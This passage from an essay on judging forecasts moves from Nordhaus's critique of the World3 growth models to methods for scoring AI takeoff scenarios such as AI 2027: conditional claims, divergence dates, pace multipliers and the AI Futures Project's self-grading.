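Nebel's search changed the model's numbers but kept its equations. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, the best-known early critic of this kind of model, attacked the equations themselves. In 1973 he reviewed *World Dynamics*, in which the MIT engineer Jay Forrester described World2, the smaller model that came before World3. Forrester had founded system dynamics, the method of modelling with stocks, flows and feedback loops. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends both models, quotes the review in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2, wrote that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies, and called this "measurement without data".

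Taken literally, the charge was too strong. Bardi and the Branderhorst thesis both reply that the modellers used historical data to choose their constants. In *Lethal Model 2*, a review of the second *Limits* book, Nordhaus (1992) conceded that the World3 team had apparently calibrated some equations, but complained that they had not estimated the equations for human behaviour statistically. In Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), Meadows defends the numbers by saying that the model fits the trends from 1900 to 1970. That fit shows that the numbers together reproduce those trends, but individual numbers could still be wrong because errors can cancel out, as BAU's did for births and deaths.

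The argument over birth rates shows how hard it is to test one link in a model against an overall trend. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus said that Forrester had the population growing faster as people grew richer, when nearly every study found the opposite. He said that changing this assumption in a simplified version of the model turned the collapse into greater affluence than the world had ever seen. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one relationship, which held food, crowding and pollution constant, and compared it with data in which all three varied. When they ran the full model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as in the data.

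Forrester was right that the data did not refute his assumptions, but he was wrong to conclude that the data supported them. Birth rates would fall as income rose if wealth led people to have fewer children. They would also fall if wealth led people to have more children but other changes that came with growth reduced births by a larger amount. Both explanations fit the same curve, but they lead to opposite advice because growing richer helps to stabilize the population only in the first case.

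### Prices, substitution and technology

Nordhaus and other economists also objected that the models left out how people respond to scarcity. When copper runs short, its price rises, so firms use less, recycle more, switch to other materials and look for new deposits. Nordhaus complained to Oltmans that in Forrester's model people just keep going over the cliff like lemmings.

Forrester told Oltmans that prices determine who gets a scarce resource but cannot increase the amount in the earth's crust. He said his model did include the extra capital and labour needed to use poorer deposits, but in physical terms instead of money. He expected adding prices to make the system less stable. He had accounted for technology by counting scientific knowledge as part of capital, because both accumulate, wear out and raise output.

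By 1992 Nordhaus agreed with part of this. He wrote that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". The outcome then depends on how easily capital and labour can replace resources and on how fast technology improves. He illustrated this with a small growth model in which such replacement is always possible:

growth of output per person = (h − 0.25%) ÷ 0.8

Here h is the yearly rate of technological progress. The 0.25% is the progress needed to offset limited land and shrinking resources when population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5%. Dividing by 0.8 allows for the extra capital that growth makes possible. Rich countries had achieved progress of 1–2% a year, well above the threshold. Nordhaus read the *Limits* models as assuming no progress, in which case living standards decline.

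Near the model's threshold, a good fit can leave open whether living standards will shrink or grow forever. They shrink if progress is 0.2% a year and grow if it is 0.3%. But the two paths differ by only 0.125% a year, so at a tolerance of 20% their divergence date is 146 years away, and a century of data on living standards could fit both.

Defenders of World3 answer that the team had tested more optimistic assumptions. In some runs with unlimited resources and fast technological progress, growth still ended because of pollution or another limit. Nordhaus replied that the tests he examined, such as doubling resources or farm output, did not change the essential assumptions. A single doubling postpones a limit only once, while continuing progress can postpone it repeatedly.

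Direct evidence on extraction was mixed. Nordhaus reported that between 1973 and 1989 output per hour fell by 3.5% a year in American oil and gas production, as one would expect from depletion, but rose by 6% a year in copper mining and 3.4% a year in coal mining. Because World3 treats resources as a single stock, a good fit could hide that depletion was affecting some resources and not others.

### Rules for judging other scenarios

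An evaluator can apply the same checks to an AI scenario:

1. Work out the divergence date for each pair of rival explanations before looking at the fit. If AI-written research code and larger purchases of chips predict the same test scores until purchases slow down, scores from earlier years should earn neither explanation credit for the cause.
2. Score the variable that carries the mechanism separately. In *AI 2027* that is the speed of research. Accurate forecasts of company revenue should not make up for a miss there.
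3. Keep every dated version. When forecasters revise a scenario, the old version still gets a score on all data since its publication, and the new one only on data that arrive after the revision.
4. Hold data back. A modeller can fit a takeoff model to AI systems released before 2025, forecast the later ones and compare the errors with those of a simple trend line.
5. Check the fitted values against direct measurements. If a model matches the record only by assuming that AI tools triple a researcher's output, studies of researchers should find something close to a tripling.
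6. Remove the disputed link and fit the model again. If a takeoff model without any feedback from AI to AI research forecasts held-out data just as well, the data do not yet support the feedback loop, however closely the original curve followed them.

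## Writing conditional claims that can be checked later

An evaluator can apply these checks only if the scenario makes a definite claim. Many statements about takeoff are too vague to score. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) opens with the remark that AI agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. That is a reasonable way to introduce a study, but nobody could score it as a forecast, because "may" allows any outcome and a reader can't tell which trends have to hold or for how long.

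Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a similar problem. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a critic had to define the term more precisely before giving the prediction a probability of about 6%. When critics have to supply the definition, the forecaster can reply that the critics tested the wrong claim. The critic also wished Anthropic had predicted some earlier milestones.

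### What the writer should state

For each important claim in a scenario, the writer can set down eight things:

1. The antecedent, with a threshold that tells a scorer whether it has happened.
2. The causal link, meaning how the antecedent produces the effect and what else might produce it.
3. The observable and its data source, with a fallback in case the source fails.
4. The size of the effect, and the baseline for measuring it.
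5. A probability distribution over dates, with a share for "never".
6. An input-indexed version, which replaces the date with a measured input such as computing power.
7. A named rival scenario, and the divergence date between the two.
8. The result that would make the writer give up the causal link.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold that comes close to this form because it specifies a size, a baseline and a test of cause. According to the summary in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met only if Anthropic sees or expects its AI's overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra computing power or other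 inputs.

The words "expect" and "plausibly" still leave room for dispute. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted her colleagues' report on Anthropic as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

### Two meanings of "if A, then B"

In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B does not, so it is true whenever A does not happen. On this reading, someone who wrote in 2020 that "if AI automates all coding by 2022, research will speed up tenfold" was right because AI did not automate all coding by 2022.

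Forecasters need the probability of B given A, which ignores the cases without A. Suppose A has a 10% chance of happening, and B follows it 20% of the time. Out of 100 possible futures:

| What happens | Number of futures | "If A, then B" as a logical statement | As a forecast of B given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | True | B occurred |
| A, but not B | 8 | False | B did not occur |
| No A | 90 | True | Does not apply |

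The logical statement is true in 92 of the 100 futures. The probability of B given A is 2 out of 10, or 20%. In general:

P(if A, then B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B given A))

P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

The opposite statement, "if A, then not B", is true in 98 of the futures, so a forecaster could assert both with great confidence and tell the reader nothing about what A leads to. Any forecaster could look reliable by choosing antecedents that almost never happen. A government deciding whether to let companies automate their research needs to know the 20% probability of B given A. That probability equals the share of futures in which "if A, then B" is true only when A is certain to happen or B is certain to follow it.

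A claim about the probability of B given A can't be scored if A never happens. It also doesn't show that A causes B. The richest companies may be the first to automate their coding and also the biggest buyers of chips. Research would then be fast wherever AI does the coding, even if the extra chips were the only cause. The writer can rule out this rival cause in the condition, as in "If AI does the coding *and* the company's computing power grows no faster than before, research speeds up with probability p."

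### Rewriting the 1.9x speed-up

*AI 2027* depicts OpenBrain's AI software research as running 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would without AI. The paper defines this to mean that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would otherwise make in 1.9 weeks, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The figure excludes progress from additional computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates at about half of the total. If that half continued at its old rate, overall progress would be only 1.45 times as fast (half of 1.9 plus half of 1).

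Speedup estimates are easy to confuse because they can measure different things. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. That is ahead of the scenario on that measure, since the scenario's 1.9 is for something other than overall progress. They also warned that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

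Here is how the team might have written the claim in April 2025. The probabilities are invented, but the 20% for the end of 2026 follows Alexander's suggestion to read the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Antecedent | At a leading AI company, AI writes at least 90% of new code for six months in a row (40% by the end of 2026) |
| Causal link | Faster coding lets researchers try more ideas on the same chips |
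| Observable and source | Progress on algorithms, estimated by outside evaluators with access to the company; failing that, a staff survey with fixed wording |
| Effect and baseline | By the end of the six months, progress is at least 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI (45%, given the antecedent) |
| Dates | The first company reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026 (20%), 2027 (45%) or 2030 (70%), later (15%) or never (15%) |
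| Input-indexed version | A company reaches 1.9 within six months of starting to use a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations (60%) |
| Rival and divergence date | The "Plateau" scenario; late 2026 |
| Refuting result | A year after a company meets the antecedent, even the evaluators' highest plausible estimate is below 1.5 (5%, given the antecedent) |

The probabilities have to be consistent. A 40% chance of the antecedent times a 45% chance of the effect given the antecedent is 18%. If the overall probability that a company reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026 is 20%, that leaves two percentage points for reaching it some other way. If the writer had put the overall probability at only 10%, one of the three figures would have to change, because the total can't be less than 18%.

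Choosing the data source is the hardest part. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A scorer using the speed answers would conclude that the 1.9 threshold was easily met, while one using the value answers would be unsure. Neither question measures a company's progress on algorithms.

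Experiments avoid some of the problems with self-reports, but they can fail too. METR (2026) found that its trial of AI's effect on software developers had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably lowered the measured speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered. And it couldn't measure working time properly for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

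Evaluators inside a company can see much more than outsiders can. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders largely have to trust its judgement. A writer who names such a source should therefore say in advance whose estimate settles the claim, and what happens if the company stops giving evaluators access.

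The baseline also needs a fixed value. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it put the research speed-up behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of that year. Its revised estimates for the end of 2025 were close to its original estimates for the start. The writer should record the starting estimate with the claim, and a scorer who later revises it should report the result under both the original and revised estimates.

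The input-indexed version allows for chips arriving late. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 200 times as many as GPT-4's. If companies take two years longer to reach that scale, the claim is checked two years later. But companies rarely publish these figures. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier, and stressed how uncertain this was. Companies might also reach 1.9 with much smaller models. The claim's condition would then never be met, so the writer should add that this outcome counts against the scenario's estimate of the computing power needed.

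The writer can take the rival scenario from *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and AI capabilities have levelled off by late 2026. Yet coding agents are routine by mid-2026, and the largest models have used well over 10²⁷ operations in training. Because *AI 2027* also includes widespread AI coding and huge training runs, the writer can distinguish the two scenarios by the speed of research instead.

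"Plateau" gives no multiplier, so suppose it stays at 1.2. *AI 2027* puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of the year and 3 in January 2027. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 2, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, which suggests a measurement error of roughly a factor of 1.5 either way. The two scenarios differ by a factor of only 1.25 in early 2026, which is too small to detect with that much error. By the end of the year they differ by a factor of almost 1.6, which is just large enough.

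A single miss cannot refute a 45% forecast, so the refuting result in the table is one the writer gives only a 5% chance if the mechanism works as described. If it happens, the writer should give up the link, or at least explain publicly why they are keeping it. Missing 1.9 at the end of 2026 would mean much less, since the writer gave that date only a 20% chance.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

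Each extra event in a scenario is another chance to be wrong. If a scenario needs ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty events, it is about 12%.

Links in a takeoff scenario are rarely independent. If ten links each had a 90% chance and always held or failed together, the whole story would also have a 90% chance. In a causal chain, the writer should estimate the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones have held, then multiply the estimates. The product is the probability of that particular story, and other stories may lead to the same ending. In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027, but the research loop could run without the theft, so a writer defending only the loop should leave the theft out of the multiplication.

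Readers tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes a cause, even though adding a condition can't raise its probability. In an experiment reported in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations must be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

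A scenario gives reasons like these throughout, so a good one will usually seem more likely than it is. The detail is still useful. Kokotajlo's team wrote that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. But readers need to know which details the writer would bet on.

### Labelling forecasts and illustrations

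Scenario writers should give each forecast a probability and note which broader event each illustrative detail stands for. In *AI 2027*, spies copy the model's weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers. The number 25 is an illustrative detail of a broader forecast, that China steals the weights of a leading American model by a certain date, and that forecast should have a probability.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario by Romeo Dean, one of the *AI 2027* team, includes several notes on which parts of the story he believes. Dean has China make rapid progress in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, but notes that after talking to experts he considers this pace closer to his 30th percentile than his 50th. He also says he no longer believes in the story's main source of robot training data. Another note explains that takeoff speed is why the United States loses control of its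 AI in one ending and China keeps control in the other. Without that note, a reader could easily have inferred that Dean thinks China is inherently better at preventing an AI takeover, which he doesn't.

Some labels apply to a whole period. *AI 2027* notes that its story through the end of 2026 rests largely on extrapolated trends, and that later events are far harder to predict because of AI's effect on research. Its authors thought the progress depicted for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Readers who remember only the month-by-month headings will miss this range, so writers should repeat it beside the dates.

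### Two scenarios that people misread

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict a collapse by 2000, though many critics have said it did. Even in its standard run, industrial output per person keeps growing until about 2015. Turner found the mistake in scientific journals, newspapers and teaching material for children. The United Nations Environment Programme also repeated it in a 2002 report on the state of the world's environment.

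Turner traced part of the misreading to a 1972 review in the New York Times, in which three economists wrote that every simulation ended in collapse, though some of the book's runs do not. Later critics quoted figures from a table that showed some mineral reserves running out within decades, and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves and gave longer lifetimes. The book's warning against treating its graphs as exact predictions didn't prevent these mistakes. A plain sentence beside the graph, saying that growth continues until after 2000 in the standard run, would have been harder to overlook.

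With *AI 2027*, readers confused the most likely year with the median. The two can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example:

| | Before 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% | 33% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, provided the last 33% of the probability is spread over many years. But the cumulative probability reaches 45% at the end of 2028 and 57% at the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the event comes after 2027, so a critic would be wrong to say her forecast had failed if the event hasn't happened by the start of 2028.

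Alexander explained the difference on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the day of publication. He wrote that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it "would be annoying", and that several members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. But the scenario's title gave the year without this explanation. In November 2025 the team added a clarification to the scenario's front page, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post about its changing forecasts, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The team could have given the median and a range in a one-line subtitle to the scenario.

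### Forecasts, recommendations and explorations

Scenario writers should also say what kind of scenario they have written. *AI 2027* describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so scorers can hold Kokotajlo's team to its dates, probabilities and causal links.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes a future that the team would like governments to bring about. In it, countries agree to slow AI development, and people hand over control to AIs in 2040. Because the plan is a recommendation, governments' failure to adopt it would not make it a failed forecast. The team is still accountable for its conditional claims, such as how likely inspectors would be to catch a country that broke the agreement, and for any probability it gives that governments will sign one.

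A recommended scenario needs labels even more than a forecast does. A team may have chosen an event because they want it, think nothing better is politically possible, or needed it for the story. A reader who sees "2040" in the title can't tell whether the team hopes for a handover in that year, expects one, or would prefer to wait much longer.

Exploratory scenarios are not meant to show which future is likely. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive". Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The researchers discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into broad types. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

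Probabilities can't be inferred by counting the scenarios. The team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. If AI progress doesn't level off as it does in "Plateau", that doesn't mean the set has failed.

The paper defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but describes it as at least one year when explaining which combinations it excludes. A scorer could not apply both definitions.

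The team is also responsible for what it ruled out. It dismissed as unrealistic a US–China AI arms race without automated AI research. By its definitions, such a race would mean that both governments launched projects to outpace each other, such as investments of over $10 billion, before AI could speed up research threefold. If that happened, the team would have been wrong to rule it out, even though it never predicted which future would come.

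## Measuring how fast events run relative to a scenario

When a scenario gives dates and quantities, a scorer can measure how far the world has progressed through the scenario, as well as check whether each claim came true. The AI Futures Project measures progress through *AI 2027* with a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

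### Working out the pace

The scorer takes a value observed in the real world, finds when the scenario reached it, and divides:

pace = time the scenario took to reach the value ÷ time the real world took

The pace is the time an event takes in the scenario divided by the time it takes in reality, both counted from the scenario's start. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The scenario has OpenAI reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI actually reached that valuation in October 2025, six months after the start, so the pace is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

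Lifland gave the team's figure as 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Rounding to whole months is enough to explain the difference. Measured in days from 3 April, the pace could be as low as 0.28 (for 1 June in the scenario and 31 October in reality) or as high as 0.49 (for 30 June and 1 October). Rounding matters less over longer periods. Two years after the start, moving the scenario's date by a month changes the pace by about 0.04.

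The pace is different from the ratio of actual to predicted values. Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue doubling every three months and reaching $40 billion after a year, but the real company has $20 billion by then. The real company has half the predicted revenue but is only three months behind, because the scenario had it reaching $20 billion after nine months. Its pace is therefore 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

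A scorer can also use the pace to adjust the scenario's later dates, by dividing each one's scheduled delay from the start by the pace. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the scenario starts. At a pace of 0.65, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project made this calculation, then shifted the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

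### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They counted only data up to the end of 2025, according to their comments on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
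| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | METR's measurements | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rises during 2025 | Ends 2025 near the scenario's starting value | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth, but perhaps no larger training run | Mostly on pace |

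SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems for AI to fix. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and models gained 2.5 of the 13 points it predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned.

Revenue and valuation formed one category, with an average pace of 80%. Valuation ran at 44%, so revenue must have run at about 116%. Within a few months, Lifland thought valuation was about on schedule too. A private company's official valuation tends to jump when it raises money, so its measured pace depends a lot on when the scorer checks it.

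Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method. When they counted each prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario's descriptions of events and found most of them on pace. For example, AI agents that book travel and order food did appear in 2025, and few people used them. Other descriptions earned little credit, such as a passage on how companies train models to follow a written set of rules, which was already true when the scenario came out, as they acknowledged. They also found the top American companies within about two months of each other, while in the scenario OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months. A pace multiplier can't express this last error, because it measures how fast events happen and not how close the companies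 are to each other.

### How weighting changes the grade

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much that matters.

| Category | Number of predictions | Pace of each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 7 | 1.0 |
| Benchmarks | 3 | 0.4 |
| Time horizon | 2 | 0.7 |
| Money | 2 | 0.8 |
| Research speed-up | 1 | 0.2 |

The average of the 15 predictions is 0.76, but the average of the five categories is 0.62. The first method gives computing power almost half of the total weight, and the second gives it a fifth.

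Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because their uncertainty about AI timelines was mostly about what a given amount of computing power would achieve, and they could track capabilities directly. Their choice gave them the lower grade, but another team could have found an equally sensible reason to choose the method that gave the higher one. Scenario writers should therefore publish their weights with the scenario.

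Another problem with averaging paces is that the result can contradict the average of the times taken. Suppose one quantity moves at half the scenario's pace and another at twice the pace. Their average pace is 1.25, so the world appears to be ahead of schedule. But the first quantity takes twice as long as in the scenario to reach its target and the second takes half as long. On average they take 1.25 times as long, so the world appears to be behind. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, avoids this contradiction and gives a pace of 1.

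### A misdrawn curve

The time horizon received two grades because the AI Futures Project had published the wrong curve. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains the error. The team meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.9. Infinitely many doublings take only about 27 months in total (4 ÷ 0.15), after which the horizon is infinite.

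The code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead. Doubling a logarithm squares the original number, so a horizon of 4 minutes becomes 16 minutes and then 256. The published curve therefore rose too quickly in 2025 but reached a similar value at the start of 2027.

The real time horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace this curve predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared the real time horizon with a typical run of their April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and got 1.04. Their newer model would have given a figure in between.

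The published prediction should keep the lower grade. The higher one is useful for judging the model, but the team picked out that run after it already knew much of the 2025 data. Before the team found the error, Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new AI models that landed near the published curve as early support for the scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that the forecasting model had not produced the curve. The team replied that the model's own path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against it.

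The same choice will affect the grade for 2026. By the end of the year, the old model's typical run reaches an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours), while a run of the newer model, adjusted to match the scenario's speed, reaches about a work year (2,000 hours). METR's measured horizon had reached about one work week by November, but that was at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter. The measured 80% horizon will probably miss both targets, but it will miss the newer model's by much more.

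### A starting value revised after publication

Most of the shortfall in the 17% for research speed-up comes from the revised baseline, although the figure looks like the scenario's worst failure, on the measure closest to its mechanism. In an invented example, a scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.30 at the start and 1.50 ten months later. The forecasters then learn that the true starting figure was 1.14, and ten months later they estimate 1.34. The speed-up has grown by 0.20, exactly as predicted, but the scenario had reached 1.34 after two months, so the formula gives a pace of 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

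If the later estimate had been 1.28, the formula would have given no sensible answer, because the scenario began above that value. In such cases a scorer should report separate results for the level and the growth since the start. The level affects how far AI still has to go before it automates research, and the growth affects how soon it will get there.

Even the people closest to the 17% figure described it differently. Second Thoughts read it as the size of the speed-up compared with the prediction. Lifland replied that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a pace of 0.83 and doesn't fit his explanation of why the figure was so low. Kokotajlo said the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected from a lower starting point. His account fits the calculation best, but the team had few direct measurements of the speed-up in 2025 and told readers it wished it had better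 ones.

### The later grades

In a note added later to its February grading, the AI Futures Project wrote that the pace looked more like 75% with data up to July 2026. In August it gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging, and used about 75% in its forecasts. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

Changes in the grading may explain some of the rise. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where progress had mostly been on pace. It left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it makes the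 February and August figures hard to compare. The team could have made the comparison easier by grading the old set again alongside the new one.

If the figures were comparable, they would imply that events sped up sharply. At a pace of 0.65, the world would have covered 5.9 months of the scenario in the nine months to the end of 2025. At a pace of 0.75, it would have covered 11.3 months of the scenario in the fifteen months to July 2026. The difference is 5.4 months of the scenario in the last six months, a pace of 0.9. A multiplier measured from the start responds slowly to recent changes, so a scorer should also calculate one for the latest period. The AI Futures Project had already said in its April update that AI agents were improving at coding faster than it expected.

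The estimate of the research speed-up changed the most. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate for Anthropic was right. That was nineteen months after the start, so the pace was about 1.3. The February and November estimates measure the speed-up differently, but such a large change suggests that neither is very precise.

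The biggest miss in the August grading was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the team used. The team thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether it should have chosen another measure. A reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasters who talk mostly to people interested in AI will get a biased impression. One author agreed that others should trust the survey more than the team's impressions.

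The author also questioned whether public attention belonged in the multiplier, since AI doesn't improve faster or slower because people have noticed it. Attention should count when someone grades the whole scenario, because the scenario includes a prediction about it, but not when someone uses the pace to forecast when automated coding will arrive. Leaving it out would have made the team's estimated date earlier.

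In the August update, the team also counted the scenario's mid-2026 section as mostly a miss. In that section, China's government combines the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power for them. The team thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. It was more generous about the scenario's claim that Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. One version of the update cites a measured gap of seven months and another cites four, but both call the claim "basically right". A range set in advance, such as four to eight months, would have shown readers how much error the team would accept.

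### How other graders score

An independent tracker avoids multipliers and gives each of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* a status. These were its totals in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% if we exclude the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% if we also exclude the "emerging" ones. A reader's view of the scenario could differ greatly depending on which percentage they see.

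The tracker's status counts can't be compared with the AI Futures Project's 65%, which measures pace relative to the scenario. If everything happened at 90% of the scenario's pace, every dated prediction would be late, and a strict tracker might count none as on track. The status labels also don't show how late a prediction is. However, the tracker can cover events that have no natural scale, and each entry lists what would change its status.

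The tracker found that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about capabilities. Its clearest example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. Averaging this with slow benchmark scores would hide a result that matters to governments preparing for cyberattacks.

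A mid-2026 scorecard similarly gives verdicts on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was plausible. Of eight predictions, it grades three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in AI, for example, had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

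The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade and that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. By the scorecard's estimate, open Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The very best models were still proprietary, which a defender could cite, but the grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's case for locking down AI companies depends on it. The grader will change the verdict back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

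Graders can disagree even about a single number. The *AI 2027* team counted its SWE-bench Verified prediction as a clear miss, but *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called it remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in late September. It also used 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, where the team used 74.5%. They probably accepted different test conditions, since companies often report one score for a single attempt and a higher one for choosing the best of several. The team could have prevented the dispute by specifying the test conditions in the scenario.

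### Grading one's own scenario

Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result and make many of the choices that affect it. In February the *AI 2027* team mostly chose the stricter option. It averaged by category and compared its revised estimate of the research speed-up with the original prediction. It also published a spreadsheet of its figures, so outsiders could check them.

The AI Futures Project paid two outside critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems in its timelines model that the team had missed. Fixing these problems, along with a few that the team found itself, moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The team had checked the model before publication but hadn't tested how well it reproduced the past, a test that would have exposed one of the bugs.

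But outside graders can misunderstand what the forecasters meant. Second Thoughts corrected its article after Lifland and Kokotajlo replied. It had also blamed *AI 2027* for a failed prediction about propaganda from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Outside graders may also have their own interests. The person behind the *Situational Awareness* scorecard runs a website devoted to it and disclosed that he wanted people to see it.

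Forecasters and outside graders could divide the work. Before any results are in, the forecasters would state what each prediction means, where its data will come from and how much it counts. The outsiders would then fill in the observed values. The graders would also need a rule for fictional companies like OpenBrain. A reader of the February grading pointed out that different companies now lead in different areas. If a scorer combines the highest revenue from one company with the best model from another, the composite will look further ahead than any real company.

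A scenario with a multiplier below 1 can still be as accurate as its rivals, or more so. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, a pace of 0.33 to 1. By that standard, *AI 2027*'s pace of 65–75% is respectable.

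### Why one multiplier is not enough

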